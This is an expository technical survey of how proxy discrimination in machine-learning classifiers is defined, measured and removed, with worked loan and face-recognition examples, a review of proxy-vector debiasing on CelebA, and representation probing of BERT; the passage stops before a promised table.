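The American legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, whose definition both Tschantz and Weerts et al. discuss, say that a firm engages in proxy discrimination if a feature is useful to it at least partly because the feature is associated with the protected group. For example, an insurer would do this by charging higher premiums to members of a Huntington's disease support group, because membership predicts costs only through the gene. But suppose education affects both vocabulary and religious belief. An employer who selects applicants by vocabulary would then disadvantage religious people without engaging in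 proxy discrimination, because vocabulary is useful as a sign of education.

These definitions give different answers about the lender who refuses everyone in South:

| Definition | Is postcode a proxy for group? |
|---|---|
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Yes, if we object to its influence, since segregated housing makes it an effect of group |
| Datta and colleagues | Only if the tester sets the threshold at 0.16 or lower |
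| EU and UK courts, as Weerts and colleagues read them | Probably not, since the lender also refuses the 20 members of group 0 who live in South |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes, since postcode predicts the loan officers' decisions only through group |

In Europe, then, the lender's rule would probably be indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify.

### What a feature can reveal and what the model uses

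Tschantz distinguishes a feature's capacity to stand in for the protected attribute from the model's use of that feature. The capacity comes from the population, so it can exist without a classifier.

Measures that average over everyone can understate a proxy's capacity to reveal a protected attribute. In the Adult income data, Weerts and colleagues found a mutual information of 0.271 between sex and relationship to the head of the household, on a scale where 1 means the two are interchangeable. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands are men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives are women. The average is low because other categories, such as "not in family", contain many people of both sexes.

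Sharma therefore looks for the single value, or range of values, at which the group's share is highest. The cut-off for that share has to depend on the size of the group. If a group makes up half the population, a postcode where 95% of residents belong to it has raised the odds of membership by a factor of 19. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, reaching 95% would take a factor of about 614, so a fixed cut-off of 95% would rarely flag anything. Sharma fixes the factor B instead and calculates the cut-off from the group's overall share π:

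T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19, the cut-off is 95% for the large group and 37% for the small one.

A search for the proxy value that best reveals the protected attribute can also find associations that arose by chance. All 23 people in the Adult dataset whose native country is Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept native country as inextricably linked to race on this basis, because the sample is small and the Court of Justice has refused to presume that a country has only one ethnic origin. Sharma recommends setting a minimum size for the ranges and correcting for the number of comparisons.

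Capacity also varies with the place and with what other information the model has. Tschantz imagines a feature that correlates with race in the United States as a whole and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia or the world, and hiring software that is sold everywhere but used mainly in Atlanta. It isn't obvious which population to use when deciding whether the feature is a proxy. The language someone speaks at home is much better evidence of whether they are an immigrant if we also know which country they live in. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) therefore defines a proxy relative to a stated context and stated background knowledge. Tschantz warns that with so many ways to measure capacity, an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature of being a proxy.

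Checking how a classifier uses its data rules out some suspected proxies. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes how the American retailer Target used purchases to predict which customers were pregnant, and advertised baby products to them. Another shop could hold the same records but choose its advertisements based on purchases unrelated to pregnancy. A tester who checked only whether the purchase history reveals who is pregnant and affects which advertisements people see could wrongly flag this shop, even though it makes no use of pregnancy.

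Comparing offer rates can also miss a proxy that the classifier uses. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that hides its use of race by offering loans to extra people who are unlikely to accept them. Suppose it makes offers to keen applicants from mostly white postcodes and to reluctant applicants from mostly Black ones. If half the applicants in each group of postcodes are keen, both groups have an offer rate of 50%, so comparing the rates shows no difference. But the bank's program works out whether each applicant's postcode is mostly white and uses the result to decide who gets an offer.

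For this reason Datta and colleagues define proxy use by the steps inside a program and not only by its inputs and outputs. They prove that no definition based purely on the function a program computes can meet four conditions that each look reasonable:

- A model that uses the protected attribute directly has proxy use.
- It still does if a perfect predictor of the attribute replaces the attribute.
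- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute has no proxy use.

The drawback of their solution is that two programs with identical outputs can get different verdicts, and a dishonest developer could rewrite the code to hide a proxy. They assume that the developer cooperates.

European law also requires that the proxy be used as a reason for the decision, though it need not be the main reason. Weerts and colleagues find that a significant influence is enough. If a women-only gym dismisses an employee for stealing from the changing room, she could say that she would never have had access to the room but for her sex, but the reason for her dismissal is still the theft.

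### Swapping the proxy or intervening on it

Once the tester has chosen a proxy, she can replace its value in the application and leave the other inputs alone. Or she can let the change affect whatever the proxy causes. Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination by the second kind of change. With R for the classifier's score, there is none if, for every pair of values p and p′,

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)).

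A small linear model shows how far apart the two tests can be. Let A be 0 or 1, let P be an index of the applicant's neighbourhood, and let X be a measure of her debts:

- P = A + N
- X = A + 2P + M
- R = aP + X

N and M are background factors, independent of each other and of A. The number a is the weight the classifier gives to the neighbourhood. If we substitute the equation for X into the one for R, we get R = (a + 2)P + A + M.

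An applicant in group 1 with N = 0 and M = 0 has P = 1 and X = 3. If a = 0, the classifier does not use the neighbourhood, and her score is 3. Changing P to 0 while holding her debts fixed leaves the score at 3. But if her debts change with the neighbourhood, X and the score both fall to 1.

If a = −2, her score is −2 + 3 = 1. Changing P to 0 with her debts fixed raises it to 3. If her debts also change, X falls to 1 and the score is 0 + 1 = 1, the same as before. The classifier's negative weight on the neighbourhood cancels the neighbourhood's effect on debts.

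| Weight a | Change in R per unit of P, debts fixed | Change in R per unit of P, debts respond | Gap between the groups' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

A classifier can thus pass either test and fail the other. Tschantz makes the general point that neither notion of use is broader than the other. The swap shows how the classifier uses the neighbourhood entered on the form, while the full intervention shows how living somewhere else would change the score.

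Weerts and colleagues give a realistic case of a = 0. An employer screens applicants for a software job with a model that weights years of programming experience heavily and degree subject hardly at all. People who study computer science start programming earlier, so their degree affects their experience. Swapping the degree on the form hardly changes the score, but intervening on the degree does, because it also changes experience. The swap tests whether the employer marked down an applicant's degree, but anyone who thinks the choice of degree should give nobody an advantage needs the full intervention.

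Neither test shows whether the score is independent of A. With a = −2, the score is A + M, so group still affects it through debts. With a = −3, the score is M − N, which doesn't depend on group, but the classifier fails both tests. Someone who objects to every effect of race should therefore test for counterfactual fairness or a related criterion.

Kilbertus and colleagues also define individual proxy discrimination, which compares scores under do(P = p) and do(P = p′) among people with the same features x. When the score depends only on P and X, this is equivalent to the swap, so a classifier with a = 0 passes and one with a = −2 fails. Despite the name, the test compares different people rather than the same person in two neighbourhoods, because two people with equal debts in different neighbourhoods must differ in group or in M.

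### Removing proxy discrimination

To build a classifier that passes the full intervention, Kilbertus and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Intervene on the proxy to set it to a constant p.
2. Substitute the structural equations into the score until only p and the variables that nothing else causes remain.
3. Choose weights that make p drop out.
4. Fit whatever weights are still free to the training data.

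If the score is bP + cX, the first two steps give (b + 2c)p + c(A + M). The p term vanishes when b = −2c, so the classifier must have the form c(X − 2P), and training determines c. With c = 1, this is the classifier with a = −2.

The correction needs the proxy as an input, so a lender that deletes the neighbourhood from its data can't apply it and is left with a = 0. Deleting the proxy is enough only if it doesn't affect any of the remaining features. That may be true of the name on an application form but is doubtful for a neighbourhood, which can affect people's schools, jobs and debts.

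The correction also needs the number 2, the effect of P on X, and it is tempting to get this by regressing X on P. Suppose A is 0 or 1 with equal chance, which gives it a variance of 1/4, and suppose N also has a variance of 1/4. Then P has a variance of 1/2. The covariance of X and P is 1/4 (from the A in the equation for X) plus 2 × 1/2, or 5/4. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of P:

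(5/4) / (1/2) = 2.5.

People with a high P are more often in group 1, whose debts are higher by 1 for other reasons, so the regression overstates the neighbourhood's effect by including part of that difference. A lender that used X − 2.5P as its score would overcorrect, and the full intervention would move the score by −0.5 per unit of P. The lender would have removed part of the direct effect of group on debts while claiming to remove the effect of the neighbourhood. The result might still look good, because the gap between the groups' average scores would be 0.5, compared with 1 for the right correction.

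In this model, regressing X on both P and A gives the correct coefficient, 2. That requires data on the protected attribute, which lenders often don't have, and it works only if nothing else affects both neighbourhood and debts. Parents' wealth probably affects both. Kilbertus and colleagues mention instrumental variables as a way to deal with such hidden causes. A lottery for subsidised housing could serve as an instrument if winning it affected debts only by moving people to another neighbourhood.

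### Measuring how much a feature matters

Running a swap for one person gives a yes or no. To summarise a whole population, Datta and colleagues use Quantitative Input Influence, a measure that Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick introduced in 2016. For a classifier c with inputs P and X,

influence = Pr(c(P, X) ≠ c(P′, X)),

where P′ is the proxy value of another person drawn at random. In other words, the tester picks two applicants, gives the first one the second one's postcode, and records how often the decision changes.

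*Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) explains that the random draw breaks the link between the feature and the other inputs, so the measure captures explicit use of the feature, not indirect use through correlated features. The measure is a form of the swap and would be zero for the linear classifier with a = 0.

In the loan example, half the applicants live in each postcode, so the random postcode differs from the applicant's own half the time. The lender's classifier approves everyone in North and nobody in South, so the influence of postcode is 50%, even though the classifier uses nothing else. If only 10 of the 200 applicants lived in North, the same rule would have an influence of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, although each of those 10 would lose their loan in 95% of random draws. Influence can therefore be low because few people have an unusual value, even when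 that value matters a lot to those who have it.

Datta and colleagues say that a program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if it contains a step whose result has an association of at least ε with the protected attribute and an influence of at least δ on the output. The lender's program has one step, which checks whether the postcode is North. The result of that step has an association of 0.16 and an influence of 0.5, so it counts as proxy use with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25, but not if we raise the association threshold to 0.2. The definition doesn't set the thresholds, so the tester has to choose them. Datta and colleagues also leave a human to judge whether each case their software finds is acceptable, for example because the lender has a good business reason for it.

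They tried this on the Adult data, which has about 48,000 records. They imagined a bank that lends to people whose predicted income exceeds $50,000, removed sex from the data, and trained a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no conditions. The software then measured how strongly each part of the tree was associated with sex and how much it influenced the predictions. It flagged the first condition, which split people by their relationship to the head of the household.

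The repair program replaces parts of the tree with constants and keeps the change that reduces accuracy least while bringing the flagged part under a threshold. Here it kept the relationship condition and replaced a condition about years of education further down one branch. This made the relationship condition much less influential, and no part of the repaired tree exceeded both thresholds. This is a strange way to make a loan decision fairer, because the bank now ignores that difference in education for everyone on the branch. Datta and colleagues say the ideal solution would be to remove the information about sex from the relationship column, which a bank could do by merging "husband" and "wife" into "spouse". The experiment shows that the method can find proxies more convincingly than it shows that the method can repair them.

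### Applicants who could not exist

Replacing one feature at random can create hypothetical people unlike anyone in the training data. *Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) describes a town where young people have low incomes and older people have high ones. One classifier approves people with high incomes and another approves older people. The two classifiers make the same decision about every real applicant, so training on past records gives no reason to prefer either.

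Suppose half the applicants are young low earners and the rest are older high earners. Giving each applicant a random age produces a young high earner or an older low earner half the time. This changes none of the decisions of the classifier that uses income and half the decisions of the one that uses age, so the influence of age is 0 for the first and 50% for the second. The swap correctly shows how each would treat a young high earner, but small differences in training could have produced either classifier from the same data.

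Sen and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose at most a share ε of real people fall in some region of the inputs, but replacing a feature moves a share γ of people into it from outside. Then for any classifier, there is another that disagrees with it on at most a share ε of real people and gives the feature an influence of at least γ/2. There is also such a classifier with an influence of at most 1 − γ/2. If γ is close to 1, good accuracy on real applicants guarantees almost nothing about influence.

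The proposed remedy is to have an expert decide the right outcome for some of the artificial applicants, add these cases to the training data, and retrain the classifier. In tests that used another model in place of the expert, the features' influence on the classifier's decisions moved closer to their influence on the expert's, and accuracy on ordinary cases did not fall. A lender would need someone who can judge whether a 22-year-old with the income of a typical 60-year-old should get a loan. This seems feasible for age and income but harder for thirty features at once.

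It is probably better to draw the replacement age from everyone and report how many of the altered applications resemble a real one. Drawing it only from people with a similar income would make the artificial applicants realistic, but their ages would hardly change, so even the classifier that uses only age would appear not to depend on it.

### Proxies that replace one another

A classifier can depend on several proxies even if changing any one of them alone doesn't change its decision. Suppose it refuses an applicant if at least two of her postcode, surname and school suggest that she belongs to group 1. If all three do, a tester who changes them one at a time will miss this dependence, because the other two are enough for a refusal. Changing any two gets her approved.

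*Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) describes a version of Quantitative Input Influence for this, which replaces whole sets of features at once and divides the effect among them by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each feature's share is the extra effect of changing it, averaged over every order in which the tester could change the features. If we replace our applicant's features with values typical of group 0, the second change always reverses the decision. Each feature comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.

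The sum of the shares is more useful here than the shares themselves, and the tester can get it directly by changing all three features together. But she has to know which features to include. With 30 features there are over a billion possible sets, so she can't try them all. Datta and colleagues' detection software can similarly miss many weak proxies that are influential only in combination.

Tschantz shows that training a model twice, with and without the protected attribute, can mislead as a test for proxies. In this test, a fall in the weight on postcode when race is available suggests that postcode was standing in for race. But ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives two identical features a weight of 0.5 each, and if only one is available, it gets a weight of 1. By this test, each feature is a proxy for the other. Lasso regression, which tends to set some weights to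 zero, may drop either one unpredictably.

Changing the postcodes in a trained model's input shows how much that model's use of postcode contributes to the gap between groups, whereas deleting postcode and retraining shows how much the gap depends on the learning algorithm having access to it. The retrained model may rely more on surnames, and then the gap would hardly change even if the original model used postcode heavily.

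### Replacement values that suit one group

Tschantz lists several ways to remove a proxy from a trained model. The tester can delete the value, mark it as missing, or replace it with the population average, and each may give a different result. A model may fail without the value, or may have learned that people who leave the field blank are bad risks. If two postcodes are coded as 0 and 1, an average such as 0.5 matches neither of them.

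Using a real value avoids these problems but may leave one group almost unchanged. The table shows how many of the lender's decisions change in each group, depending on what replaces the applicant's postcode.

| Replacement | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| North for everyone | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| South for everyone | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| A random applicant's postcode | 50 of 100 on average | 50 of 100 on average |
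| The other postcode | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The classifier is the same in every row and treats people with the same postcode alike, whichever group they are in. A tester who set everyone's postcode to North might report that the classifier relies on postcode four times as much for group 1, but that difference comes from where the two groups live rather than from how the classifier works.

All of these tests assume that the proxy has its own column. In a photograph, information about skin colour is spread over many pixels, which also carry information about lighting and the shape of the face. Weerts and colleagues point out that a saliency map, which marks the pixels that affect a prediction most, doesn't show whether those pixels matter because of skin colour. To find that out by intervention, the tester needs images that differ only in skin colour, or a way to change the information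 about skin colour after the network has extracted it.

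## Replacing an artificial proxy vector with a reference value in an image classifier

A photograph has no column for a proxy, but an artificial proxy can be added. *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) takes the features that a neural network extracts from a face and attaches a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the person's labelled sex. The classifier is trained with this vector so that it can get information about sex from the vector instead of the face. When the classifier is in use, it receives the same average vector for everyone. The method is meant to reduce reliance on sex, not to measure it, but it comes with two measures that are easy to misread.

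### Why include the protected attribute in training

The loan officers in the first example approved 90% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, whatever the postcode. A model trained on postcode alone predicts higher approval rates for North, because postcode stands in for group. When group is added to the training data, the model's predictions no longer depend on postcode. If the lender then averages that model's predictions for the two groups, every applicant gets a predicted approval rate of 70%.

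This idea predates its use with images. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to eliminate proxy effects without banning the contentious variables. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, give an invented example about defendants who miss court dates. A criminal record adds 71 percentage points to the predicted risk when their model leaves out race, but only 54 when the model includes race, because the record no longer stands in for it. Giving everyone the same midpoint value for race then produces an average predicted risk of 64% for Black defendants and 37% for white defendants, compared with 67% and 32% for the model without race.

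Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, prove that averaging a model's predictions over the protected attribute can recover a fair score, apart from a constant that is the same for everyone. This holds if past decisions are the sum of the fair score, an amount that depends only on the person's group, and noise, and if the model has the right form and enough data.

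A face in a photograph usually reveals the person's labelled sex, so the classifier has two copies of the same information, one in the face and one in the vector. The training data don't determine which copy it will use. Ridge and lasso regression had the same problem with identical features.

### Attaching the vector and averaging it

The basic version has four steps.

1. An encoder, the main part of the network, turns the photograph x into a list of features f(x).
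2. The program attaches a vector p_b of 100 numbers, all zeros for one labelled sex and all ones for the other. The composite input is {f(x), p_b}.
3. The encoder and a small final part, called the head, learn to predict a label such as "blond" from the composite input.
4. When the classifier is in use, the program attaches a vector of 100 values of 0.5 to every photograph, so it doesn't need to know anyone's sex.

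The head gives each class a score called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, we can set the logit for "no" to zero. If the logit for "yes" is z, the probability of "yes" is then 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the head is a single linear layer, the logit is the sum of one term from the face and one from the vector. The classifier then learns a separate starting score for each sex, and the last step gives everyone the average of the two. This would explain why Zhang and colleagues found that the vector's length made little difference, since one number is enough to store a starting score.

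They justify the average vector as a causal intervention. With T for the label and X_T for the features that are relevant to it, the quantity they want is

Pr(T | do(X_T)) = Σ_b Pr(T | X_T, p_b) × Pr(p_b).

This averages the predictions under the two vectors, weighted by how common each sex is. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues instead make one prediction with the average vector. The two calculations can give quite different answers. Suppose the sexes are equally common, and a photograph has a logit of 4 with one vector and 0 with the other. The probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74. But the average logit is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88.

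The shortcut moves the average first inside the softmax function and then inside the function that produces the logits, as *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (2020) explains for a similar classifier. With a linear head, only the softmax step introduces an error. *A Theory of Local Learning, the Learning Channel* (2015) gives a formula for estimating that error and describes the approximation as good in most reasonable cases. In our example, the formula gives an error of 0.03, but the true error is 0.14. The approximation is worst when the vector has a large effect, which is what the stronger version of the method is meant to produce.

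Using the average vector instead of averaging the two probabilities often doesn't change the decision. With a linear head and equal weights, the two probabilities average more than 0.5 exactly when the two logits average more than zero, so both methods agree at a cut-off of 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.8, however, the photograph in our example would pass with the average vector and fail with the average probability. The plain average also weights the sexes wrongly if one is more common in the data. Anyone who needs accurate probabilities can calculate the exact average by running the encoder once and the small head twice, which adds little computation.

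### Hair colour and attractiveness

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 face photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. They measured bias with a version of equalized odds. Among people with the same true label ("yes" or "no"), they took the absolute difference between the shares of men and women that the classifier labelled "yes", then averaged the differences for the two true labels. For example, if a classifier recognises 90% of blond women and 50% of blond men, and wrongly labels 5% of non-blond women and 1% of non-blond men as blond, the differences are 40 and 4 percentage points, so its bias is 22 points.

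To find out whether the classifier was using the attached vector, they swapped the male and female vectors and kept the photograph the same. They call the result Counter@P:

Counter@P = average of |Pr(T = t | x, p_male) − Pr(T = t | x, p_female)|,

where t is the true label of each photograph. The photograph with logits of 4 and 0 would contribute 0.48 to this average if its true label were "yes".

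The table shows results for the standard classifier, the basic version with fixed vectors, and a stronger version that trains the vectors. The accuracy figures are for a test set with equal numbers of images for each combination of sex and label.

| | Standard | Fixed vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour: bias | 40.82 | 10.09 | 4.97 |
| Hair colour: accuracy | 78.77% | 91.53% | 92.02% |
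| Attractiveness: bias | 26.24 | 24.06 | 5.18 |
| Attractiveness: accuracy | 76.72% | 77.25% | 80.54% |

With fixed vectors, Counter@P was 0.26 for hair colour and only 0.01 for attractiveness. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the method had failed for attractiveness because the classifier did not use the vector and still got information about sex from the face. Two tasks are limited evidence, and Counter@P can also be low because the face alone makes the classifier almost certain, so that swapping the vectors hardly changes the probability. For example, lowering a logit from 10 to 6 changes the probability by only 0.002, while lowering it from 4 to 0 changes it by 0.48. The results for the stronger version are better evidence, because there the team deliberately increased the classifier's use of the vector and bias fell.

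### Training the classifier to use the vector

The stronger version replaces the zeros and ones with vectors that change during training. It scores the importance of a vector to each class c as

α_c = Y_c(x, p_b) − Y_c(x, anchor),

where Y_c is the logit for class c, and the anchor is a vector of random numbers that serves as a reference value. If the logit for "attractive" is 3 with the person's vector and 1 with the anchor, the vector's importance to that class is 2.

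Training alternates between two steps. The first is ordinary training, which adjusts the encoder and the head to predict the label. The other adjusts only the vectors and the head, to increase

exp(α_t) / Σ_c exp(α_c),

where t is the photograph's true label. This rewards the classifier when the vector on its own points towards the right answer. If most women in the training data have the label "attractive", for example, the women's vector comes to favour that answer.

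Zhang and colleagues argue that the vectors end up matching how common each label is among men and among women, so the classifier has nothing left to learn about sex from the face. But maximising the expression above does not always produce this match. If the head is linear and 70% of women have the label "attractive", the expression's average over women is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), where q is its value for "attractive" with the women's vector. This average is highest at q = 1, not at q = 0.7. The vectors would match the true shares if the program maximised the logarithm of the expression, as ordinary training usually does, but the published formula has no logarithm.

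Even a perfect match would account only for the overall difference between the sexes. Suppose makeup predicts the label "attractive" for women but not for men. The classifier then needs to weight makeup differently for each sex, and a linear head can't use the vector to do that, because the vector adds the same amount to every woman's score. The vector also can't capture variation within each sex. If annotators preferred men with softer features, information about how masculine a man looks could improve the classifier's predictions, but the vector has the same value for all men.

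The random anchor doesn't represent a neutral or typical person, and the importance score depends on it. With a linear head, suppose the women's vector adds 2 to the logit for "attractive" and the men's vector subtracts 2. An anchor that adds nothing gives scores of 2 and −2, while an anchor that adds 5 gives −3 and −7. The difference between the sexes is 4 either way, and Counter@P does not use the anchor. The published experiments vary the length of the vectors and the type of network but not the anchor, so it is hard to say how much the choice of anchor matters. Importance scores from two classifiers with different anchors are not directly comparable.

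### What a high score says about the face

The designers want the output to change a lot when the vector is replaced, because the vector will be the same for everyone once the classifier is in use. In a test that swaps an applicant's postcode, a large change is instead a warning. Counter@P measures reliance on the attached vector, not on the face.

A simple model shows how the two are related. Suppose that in the training data, being a woman raises the logit for "attractive" by 4, and that the classifier can learn this from the face, the vector or both. All three classifiers below fit the training data equally well.

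| Learned through the face | Learned through the vector | Women's advantage once everyone has the average vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −2 | 6 | −2 |

Raising the vector's effect from 0 to 4 removes the bias. Raising it to 6 creates a bias in favour of men, although Counter@P may be even higher. The training step that increases importance could cause this kind of overcorrection, particularly if it pushes q towards 1. The published bias figures wouldn't show it, because they leave out the sign of the difference.

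Because bias falls as Counter@P rises, Zhang and colleagues infer that the classifier relies less on the face. That is reasonable indirect evidence, but a gap between groups doesn't directly measure reliance. A classifier that raised young women's scores and lowered older women's by the same amount could show no gap between the sexes, even though changing a person's apparent sex would change many of its answers. A gap can also remain without any reliance on sex. If the men in the photographs have shorter hair, the classifier may miss blond men more often because their photographs show less hair.

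They also plotted the encoder's features in two dimensions and found that men and women no longer formed separate regions. This is also weak evidence, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in the full set of features, and the head might not use all of those differences.

A direct test would change the sex that the face suggests, give both versions of the image the average vector, and compare the outputs. A similar test is easy when the proxy is a background colour. In *BAdd*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) used images of handwritten digits in which 99.9% of the training examples of each digit had the same background colour. They made ten copies of each test image with different backgrounds and measured how similar the network's features were, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.42 for a standard network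 and 0.97 for one trained with a method much like that of Zhang and colleagues. The second network's features therefore depended less on colour, but the CelebA results don't show the same for sex.

Three members of Zhang's team had already devised a measure that changes the image. In *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Wang and Sang, 2022), they studied models that fill in a missing word in a caption. Their measure, CounterBias, makes slight changes to the pixels until the model takes a woman in the picture for a man, and then calculates

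CounterBias = change in the probability of the target word / change in the probability of "woman".

Suppose the probability of "woman" falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the probability of "shopping" falls from 0.60 to 0.46. Dividing the change in "shopping" by the change in "woman" gives −0.14 / −0.7 = 0.2, and the positive sign means that the model associates shopping with women. The division prevents a weak edit from looking like low reliance. However, the method uses the output of the model under test to determine whether the sex in the picture has changed, and a person might see no difference between the two images.

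### Results from other teams

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) used the stronger version as a baseline for their own method in *Marginal Debiased Network for Fair Visual Recognition*. Their bias measure is also based on equalized odds. They used CelebA and UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 face photographs, and removed some of the UTKFace training images to create a 90% association between age and the label.

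| Label (dataset) | Protected attribute | Bias, standard | Bias, trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive (CelebA) | Sex | 20.63 | 6.65 |
| Big nose (CelebA) | Sex | 23.59 | 9.23 |
| Bags under eyes (CelebA) | Sex | 17.00 | 6.03 |
| Attractive (CelebA) | Age | 22.12 | 17.65 |
| Big nose (CelebA) | Age | 17.26 | 9.15 |
| Bags under eyes (CelebA) | Age | 12.75 | 3.95 |
| Sex (UTKFace) | Age | 52.91 | 32.87 |
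| Race (UTKFace) | Age | 34.36 | 4.30 |

The method reduced bias in every row, which is useful confirmation from a team with no stake in it. The result for attractiveness and sex was also close to the original one. But the improvement for attractiveness and age was small, and predictions of sex on UTKFace remained badly biased. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of UTKFace images rose from 7% to only 39%.

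An earlier version of the paper, *Fair Visual Recognition via Intervention with Proxy Features* (Zhang, Sang and Wang, 2023), also reported a weak result for age. With the vectors, there called "proxy features", bias in predicting attractiveness fell only from 20.52 to 14.31 for age, compared with a fall from 26.24 to 7.33 for sex. Attaching one vector for sex and another for age at the same time left the bias for age at 14.57. The later paper's main comparison tests age with the labels "big nose" and "pale skin" instead of attractiveness. The method did better on those labels, so the average bias of 4.19 in that comparison probably makes the method look more effective than it is.

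Sarridis and colleagues add the vector to the image features instead of attaching it alongside them. After training, they drop the vector and retrain the head on the image features alone. On the digits with a 99.9% association, accuracy was 91.7% with the vector added, 36.5% with it attached, and 11.8% with standard training. Attaching probably did worse than adding because the head can give an attached vector zero weight. When the vector is added to the features, the same weights apply to both, so the head can't easily use one without the other. Their experiment doesn't include the step that trains the classifier to use the vector, so it is evidence against the basic version only.

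They also explain why supplying the colour helps. The few digits with unusual colours push a standard network towards using shape. At first this makes it worse on the many digits with the usual colours, so the next round of training pushes it back towards colour. If a vector already supplies the colour, the network keeps getting the usual digits right, and training on the unusual ones can continue to move it towards shape.

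Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, extend the general approach to several attributes at once. They train a separate encoder for each known attribute, combine the encoders with the main network, then fine-tune the main network to remove its dependence on those attributes.

All of these methods need labels for the protected attribute during training, but not when the classifier is in use. Sarridis and colleagues can get the labels by training a separate network on another dataset to recognise the attribute. A company that isn't allowed to record its customers' sex or race may have neither option. A tester who receives a finished classifier can't apply the method without retraining the classifier, and she also needs labels for her test photographs to calculate the bias. She could calculate Counter@P without knowing anyone's sex,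 but only if the classifier has an attached vector to swap.

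## Replacing a learned race or gender representation, and choosing the reference value

Most trained classifiers have no attached vector to swap. But a tester who can see a network's internal activity can look for the part that encodes race or sex, replace only that part while keeping the application or photograph the same, and check whether the decision changes. The tester must also choose the replacement value, and that choice can determine the result.

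### Four replacements in a small example

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation. Suppose the list has two coordinates, one for qualification and one for race, and the classifier outputs yes if their sum exceeds 5.5. The qualification coordinate is 4 for every applicant. The race coordinate is 3 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, and the groups are equally large.

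| Race coordinate | Group 0 | Group 1 | Decisions that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 + 3 = 7, yes | 4 + 1 = 5, no | |
| Other group's value | 4 + 1 = 5, no | 4 + 3 = 7, yes | All |
| Average | 4 + 2 = 6, yes | 4 + 2 = 6, yes | All of group 1 |
| Zero | 4 + 0 = 4, no | 4 + 0 = 4, no | All of group 0 |
| A random applicant's value | Yes for half | Yes for half | Half of each group |

Swapping in the other group's value reverses every decision, which shows that the classifier relies on the race coordinate. Replacing the coordinate with either the average or zero closes the gap between the groups, but the classifier accepts everyone with one value and rejects everyone with the other, so the gap alone doesn't distinguish them.

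No applicant has a value of zero. Replacing everyone's value with zero makes the classifier treat them all worse than it treated group 1, because zero is further from group 0's average of 3 than group 1's average of 1 is. The overall average depends on who applies. If 80% of applicants belonged to group 1, it would be 1.4 and the classifier would reject everyone. The midpoint between the two groups' averages would still be 2.

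Real networks rarely store race in a separate coordinate. This one might instead store the sum and the difference of qualification and race, so that group 0 has (7, 1) and group 1 has (5, 3). Changing the first coordinate of someone in group 0 from 7 to 5 would give her a qualification of 3 and a race value of 2, a combination that nobody in either group has. The tester therefore needs to find a direction, or a set of directions called a subspace, along which race varies and qualification does not.

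### Reading an attribute from a representation

One way to look for race in a representation is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts race from the representation. A successful probe shows that the representation contains information about race, but later layers may not use it. If we added a third coordinate that recorded each applicant's race, a probe could predict race perfectly, but the decision would still depend only on the sum of the first two coordinates.

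In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model, uses the grammatical information that a probe can find in it to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the direction that the probe used, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe for detailed parts of speech was only slightly more accurate, at 90%, but removing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%.

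In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the team hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. So even a finding that a model doesn't use a property applies only to the task tested.

Removing directions also does general damage, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a comparison. For parts of speech, this left accuracy at 56%, well above the 12% after removing the part-of-speech directions, so the specific information mattered. For grammatical relations between words, they had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. This reduced accuracy to 7%, but removing 738 random directions was enough to reduce it to 12%. In another control, they gave the model back the missing property and retrained its final layers. Accuracy for grammatical relations recovered to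 only 74%, so the procedure had removed more than the target property.

This matters for race, because race correlates with many things that a classifier may use legitimately. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) measured how much plain removal can overstate reliance. They used templates to generate sentences about people's moods, with names and pronouns that signalled race and sex, and trained a classifier to recognise five moods. With the templates, they could change the race or sex in a sentence and measure the true effect. The table gives the sum of the absolute changes in the five probabilities.

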